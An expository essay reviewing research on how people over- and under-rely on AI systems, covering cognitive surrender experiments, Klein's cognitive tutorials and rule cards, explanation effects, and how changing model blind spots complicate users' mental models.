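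In the first experiment, held in a laboratory, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot. Those working alone got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65.3 to 77.0 per cent, although about half its answers were wrong.

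In the third experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers, so they had become more selective rather than just more sceptical. Because everyone in that group received both money and feedback, the experiment cannot show which of the two helped.

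These results show that people often fail to catch a confident error, but not how often over-reliance happens in ordinary use, because the researchers chose how often the chatbot was wrong. Participants in the same experiment also often relied on the chatbot too little. They consulted it on only about half the puzzles, and they got 29 per cent wrong even when they could have got a correct answer by asking it.

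Applying the first experiment's rates to a more accurate AI gives a rough idea of how the balance changes:

| Out of 100 puzzles | AI right on 50 | AI right on 95 |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows a wrong answer | 21 | 2 |
| The person asks, then rejects a right answer | 2 | 4 |
| The person doesn't ask, though the AI would have been right | 23 | 43 |
| Total the person gets right | 51 | 69 |

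With the weaker AI, these participants would score about the same as someone who accepted everything (50). With the stronger one, they would score 26 points lower than someone who accepted everything. The second column probably exaggerates the problem, since people would ask an AI more often if they found it was nearly always right, and some of those who don't ask solve the puzzle themselves. Still, the same habits that lead to many cases of over-reliance on a poor system lead mostly to under-reliance on a good one. Shaw drew a similar lesson in an interview for *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026): "The key issue is calibration".

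A broader set of experiments also shows signs of under-reliance. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The user in the earlier example who followed the AI on random cases also performed at a level between that of the person alone and the AI alone.

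Combining people with AI tended to improve performance when the people were better than the AI and to reduce it when the AI was better. A person with the final say over an AI's answers can score below the AI alone only by changing more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Such losses therefore suggest that people relied on the AI too little, or at least overrode it in the wrong cases.

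The meta-analysis covered experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, before the current generation of AI. If the Microsoft results carry over to practice, AI is now better than people at more tasks, and people's interventions in those tasks tend to do harm. Under-reliance would then be the more common error in those tasks, but over-reliance would remain the bigger danger wherever a system is weak or its errors are rare but severe.

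Microsoft's study cannot settle this for medicine, because it compared physicians with the AI and did not observe physicians using it. EconoTimes reports that the company plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers there will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones, which won't show how often physicians would wrongly follow or reject the AI's advice either.

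## Can users learn where an AI system fails?

In Klein's approach, users must both form an accurate mental model of where a system fails and use it when deciding whether to follow the system's output. A radiologist could know that a program does badly on blurred scans but still accept its reading of one at the end of a long shift.

### Tools for teaching failure

Klein and his colleagues treat the first step largely as a matter of training. In *Naturalistic Decision Making Tools*, Klein (2020) listed the methods his field had produced and put the AIQ toolkit under training, alongside tactical decision games and a tool for plant operators.

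Part of that toolkit is the Mental Model Matrix, a grid of four cells for finding gaps in what people believe about a system. ShadowBox gives machine translation as an example of a technology that many people can operate without knowing why it makes mistakes. For someone who uses it to read foreign documents, the matrix might look like this:

| | Capabilities | Limitations |
|---|---|---|
| The system | How it works: it predicts likely wording in the reader's language from patterns in existing texts | How it fails: it can produce a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning, especially for slang, specialist terms and ambiguous words |
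| The user | How to make it work: state the subject and setting of the document, and ask a speaker of the language to check passages that matter | How the user gets confused: they take smooth wording as a sign of accuracy and query only the sentences that read badly |

The Cognitive Tutorial turns such knowledge into a short course, somewhere between an instruction manual and a training module. It identifies where users' mental models differ from what the system does, and teaches the boundary conditions, common errors and workarounds that experienced users have learned. A lesson on the translator could show a plain sentence that it translates correctly and an idiom that it gets wrong, then ask the learner to predict what it will do with a third sentence.

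Mueller and Klein argued for this kind of teaching in 2011. Mueller and colleagues later summarised the advice: users should try a tool for themselves, watch it succeed and fail, and learn its boundary conditions in particular. The later paper explains that contrasting cases help because, when two cases differ in one respect and the system gets only one right, the learner can infer that the difference caused the error. Examples picked at random may not help at all.

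The group also revised its scorecard for explanations, now called the Explanation Scorecard. The version in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023) has seven levels. Diagnoses of failure used to be the top level, but two levels now rank above it: exploration, in which users change an input to see how the output changes, and feedback through which user and system both adapt.

### Experiments with cognitive tutorials

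The most direct test of the tutorials is *Explicit Rule Learning* (Linja, 2023), by a doctoral student whom Mueller supervised. Linja ran five experiments with students who were new to the systems involved. In the first four, the students learned about a simple program that classifies handwritten digits, then predicted how it would classify new ones. Because Linja chose the digits so that the program got half of them wrong, guessing would score about 50 per cent.

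The full tutorial consisted of rule cards followed by practice questions with immediate feedback. Each card described a pattern in words, with examples that fitted it, examples that did not, and a figure for how often it held. According to one card, the program often reads a 0 as a 6 when the writer leaves the circle open. Every student received different training for different pairs of digits, so Linja could compare the methods within the same people.

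| Percentage of predictions correct | Experiment 1 (58 people) | Experiment 2 (51) | Experiment 3 (45) | Experiment 4 (46) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 65 | 73 | 74 |
| Mixed examples of success and failure | 56 | 69 | 81 | – |
| Rule card only | – | – | – | 85 |
| Practice only | – | 73 | 87 | 88 |
| Rule card and practice | – | 73 | 92 | 91 |

Several of these results are disappointing for the method. In the first experiment, students given only examples scored close to chance, and those who saw only the program's successes scored 51 per cent. In the second, adding the rule card to practice did not help. In the fourth, the full tutorial did not reliably beat practice alone.

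Much of the benefit seems to come from practice, which fits Mueller and Klein's argument for experience. But the feedback after each practice question also covered which rule applied and why, so the "practice only" group received the rules too. The experiments therefore cannot separate the effects of experience and explanation.

The scores above 90 per cent are also partly due to the choice of test questions. From the third experiment on, Linja kept only digits to which exactly one rule applied, and even untrained students then did better. The rules are less reliable for ordinary digits. In Linja's counts, the program read 78 of 100 open zeros as 6 and 60 of 100 closed zeros as 0. Someone who applied that rule perfectly to all 200 would predict the program's reading correctly for 138 of them, or 69 per cent.

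The fifth experiment used a harder system, Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which drives the car while a person supervises. Linja took the rules from problems that drivers had reported on social media in the first six weeks after the software's wider release in October 2021. One rule was that the car tends to drive down the middle of residential streets that have no lane markings. Forty-seven licensed drivers studied two of four rules. They then watched 12 video clips that froze at a critical moment and wrote down what the car would do next. They scored 30 per cent higher on the rules they had studied.

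Participants' average trust rating for the software fell from 3.07 at the start to 2.87 after the training and 2.70 after the test. Linja sees this partly as a drawback and suggests that trust may need to recover. By the standard that Mueller and Klein share, however, the fall is a good result if it reflects real weaknesses in the software. The ratings don't show whether it does, because participants rated the system as a whole and not its handling of, say, streets without lane markings. Some participants also said that the questions on rules they had not studied surprised them, which may have lowered their ratings. Of 13 people Linja interviewed afterwards, four said the training made them more likely to buy such a car and five said less likely.

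So novices can learn clear, stable patterns of failure in under an hour, at least well enough to pass a test right afterwards. But participants in these experiments never had to decide when to take over from the car, which is the step that matters in real driving.

### When knowledge and explanations misfire

Older experiments on that second step are less encouraging. In 2003 Dzindolet and colleagues reported three studies in which students searched for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with help from an automated detector. Students who saw the detector make errors came to distrust it, even when it was reliable. Telling them why the detector might err restored their trust and made them rely on it more, including when that was unwarranted.

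One plausible reason is that the explanation worked as an excuse, because an error seems less worrying once people know the reason for it. Learning that shadows can cause the detector to make errors, for example, would help students only if they could tell which pictures contain misleading shadows and then checked those pictures more closely. Otherwise they would know more about the detector but be no better at deciding when to follow it.

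Two equally accurate AI systems can also be very different to work with, because some failures are easier to learn than others. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal and colleagues had people repeatedly decide whether to accept an AI's recommendation in a simulated task. Participants had to work out the AI's "error boundary", the line between the cases it got right and those it got wrong. They did better when a few features were enough to describe the boundary and when the AI failed consistently on one side of it. Muir and Moray's plant operators also coped better with constant errors than with random ones.

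Bansal and other colleagues tested how an AI's explanations affect people's decisions in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Participants judged whether reviews were positive and answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

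Klein's group can fairly reply that the explanations in this study supported individual answers, and that nobody taught the participants where the AI tended to fail. Arguing for a single answer is close to the persuasion that Mueller and colleagues warn about. The result is therefore strong evidence against the idea that any explanation at all will make people's reliance on AI more appropriate, but weaker evidence against tutorials about where the AI fails.

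Another approach changes when people see the AI's advice rather than how it is explained. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), compared ordinary explanations with "cognitive forcing" in an experiment with 199 people. Some participants had to make their own decision before they saw the AI's, some had to wait for its advice, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

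### The same problems with language models

All of this research predates today's chatbots, but experiments with language models have found similar results. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, as Bansal and colleagues had found four years earlier. Links to sources and inconsistencies within the explanation reduced reliance on incorrect answers, and both give users something to check against the answer.

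Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers. Longer explanations raised their confidence even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect how confident the model was in each answer, people's judgments of its accuracy improved. Such wording can flag a single doubtful answer, which a tutorial cannot do because it describes kinds of cases. It helps only to the extent that the model's confidence predicts its errors.

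In the cognitive surrender experiments, participants with money at stake and feedback on every answer became more selective about when to rely on the AI. Feedback was also part of the most successful training in Linja's experiments. Outside the laboratory, though, people often never find out whether the AI's answer was right.

A change in trust may also fail to change behaviour. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies and found that people who reported less trust did not consistently rely on the AI less. Only one of the six, by Klingbeil and colleagues in 2024, deliberately exposed people to an AI's errors, and it found that reliance fell less than trust and over-reliance persisted. One experiment is thin evidence for a general rule, but it is a reason to doubt that the drivers in Linja's study, who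 trusted the software less after training, would have intervened more often.

### Blind spots that move

Users who act on what they know about an AI system still need that knowledge to stay accurate. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, argued in *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that this gets harder as AI advances, because people are less able to understand more intelligent and adaptive systems and work out their limitations. She also argued that the more naturally a system communicates, the harder it is for people to judge how far to trust it.

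Language models fit this description well. Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, point out that tasks that look alike to a person, such as writing a poem in Spanish and writing one of exactly 25 words, can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. They add that what models can do keeps changing, so a fixed mental model soon goes out of date. For example, their own paper, from January 2026, cites a success rate below 2 per cent on a set of hard mathematics problems as a sign of models' limits, but that figure comes from models released in 2024.

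By November, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) could cite AI-assisted proofs of major mathematical results. In *Humanity's First Exam*, they asked why models still fail at things most people find easy. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions in groups of four close variants. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly on every repeated try, the average fell to 86 per cent.

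This gap is awkward for Klein's approach. Given several tries, the five models could solve something in every group, so they had the ability but used it inconsistently. A model that counts the mugs correctly may still fail on a similar picture, or even on the same one, so a user learns less from seeing a correct answer than it seems. Rules about kinds of question will not predict these errors.

However, visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, a pattern that a tutorial could teach. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, half of them about pictures, and gets three wrong, including two about pictures. A user who checks all 50 answers about pictures will catch two of the three errors, which is a real gain but takes 25 checks for each error caught.

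What users learn about an AI system's failures may soon be out of date. Kelly and colleagues built their questions from ones that at least one of five models had got wrong in May or June 2026. By November, the best models got nearly all the questions right on a single try, so a list of the earlier failures would have been a poor guide to them. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, found that a higher overall score does not make a model better at everything. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra ranked first on more abilities than any other model, but it was worse than Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colours. Someone who switched from Qwen to GPT-6-Astra for its overall strength would therefore face a weakness they had not had to deal with before.

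Other weaknesses are widely shared. Every model in the same test did badly at counting, scoring between 4.6 and 27.5 per cent. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models by cause. When five or more models failed a task, typically 80 per cent of them failed for the same reason. This is good news for Klein, because a lesson about a shared weakness is more likely to still apply when the model changes. It suggests that tutorials should concentrate on shared weaknesses and leave out the quirks of one release.

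Outdated lessons about where an AI fails can do harm as well as waste effort. In another 2019 paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal and colleagues showed that an update can make an AI more accurate and yet lead its users to perform worse. Suppose a translator gets 90 of 100 sentences right, and eight of its ten errors are in idioms. A user who has every idiom checked misses two errors. An update then raises the translator's accuracy to 95 per cent, but its five errors are now all in long sentences with ordinary words. The user still has only the idioms checked, and so misses all five.

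Linja expected systems to change and proposed rule cards that show the old behaviour beside the new. Replacing a card takes little work once somebody has noticed the change. The Tesla material took less than six weeks to develop, which is fast for a training course, but the software may change again in that time. In one sample rule for Google Translate, Linja warns that it might turn "she caught a cold" into "she captured a cold". Translation systems now usually handle that idiom, so a user who followed the card would check the wrong sentences.

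### What continual exploration costs

Klein's best reply is already in his and Hoffman's account of trust as exploration. If users never stop asking where a system works, a change in its blind spots does not refute this approach. A tutorial then gives them a first list of things to test, and each new release is a reason to test them again. On this view, the user who kept checking idioms was wrong to treat an old lesson as permanent.

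The reply is sound, but following it would take the user a lot of work. If a system fails on 3 per cent of cases of some kind, a user who checks ten of them has only about a one in four chance of seeing a failure. For a 95 per cent chance, they would need to check about 100. Ten or so cases may be enough to form a reasonable first mental model, but they are far too few to find the remaining errors of a good system. The user would also have to repeat the work for each kind of task and after each important update.

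Checking also requires knowing the right answer. A person who cannot read the original document cannot test the translator. A physician can test a diagnostic program only by working through cases independently or waiting to learn what happened to the patients. Exploration is therefore easier for skilled people than for those who turn to AI because they lack the skill. Even people who can do it may resent the effort, as the poor ratings for cognitive forcing suggest.

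Users can share some of this work. The posts that Linja collected contained 273 separate statements about the car's behaviour, probably more than any one driver would have gathered in six weeks. An employer could collect such reports and revise its tutorial after each update, so that most users would need to test only the cases peculiar to their own work. But reports of failures don't show how often the failures happen. Linja could not measure the rates for the Tesla rules and graded them low, medium or high instead, partly by how dangerous they were. A driver who studied those cards would know what to watch for, but not how much attention to give each risk.
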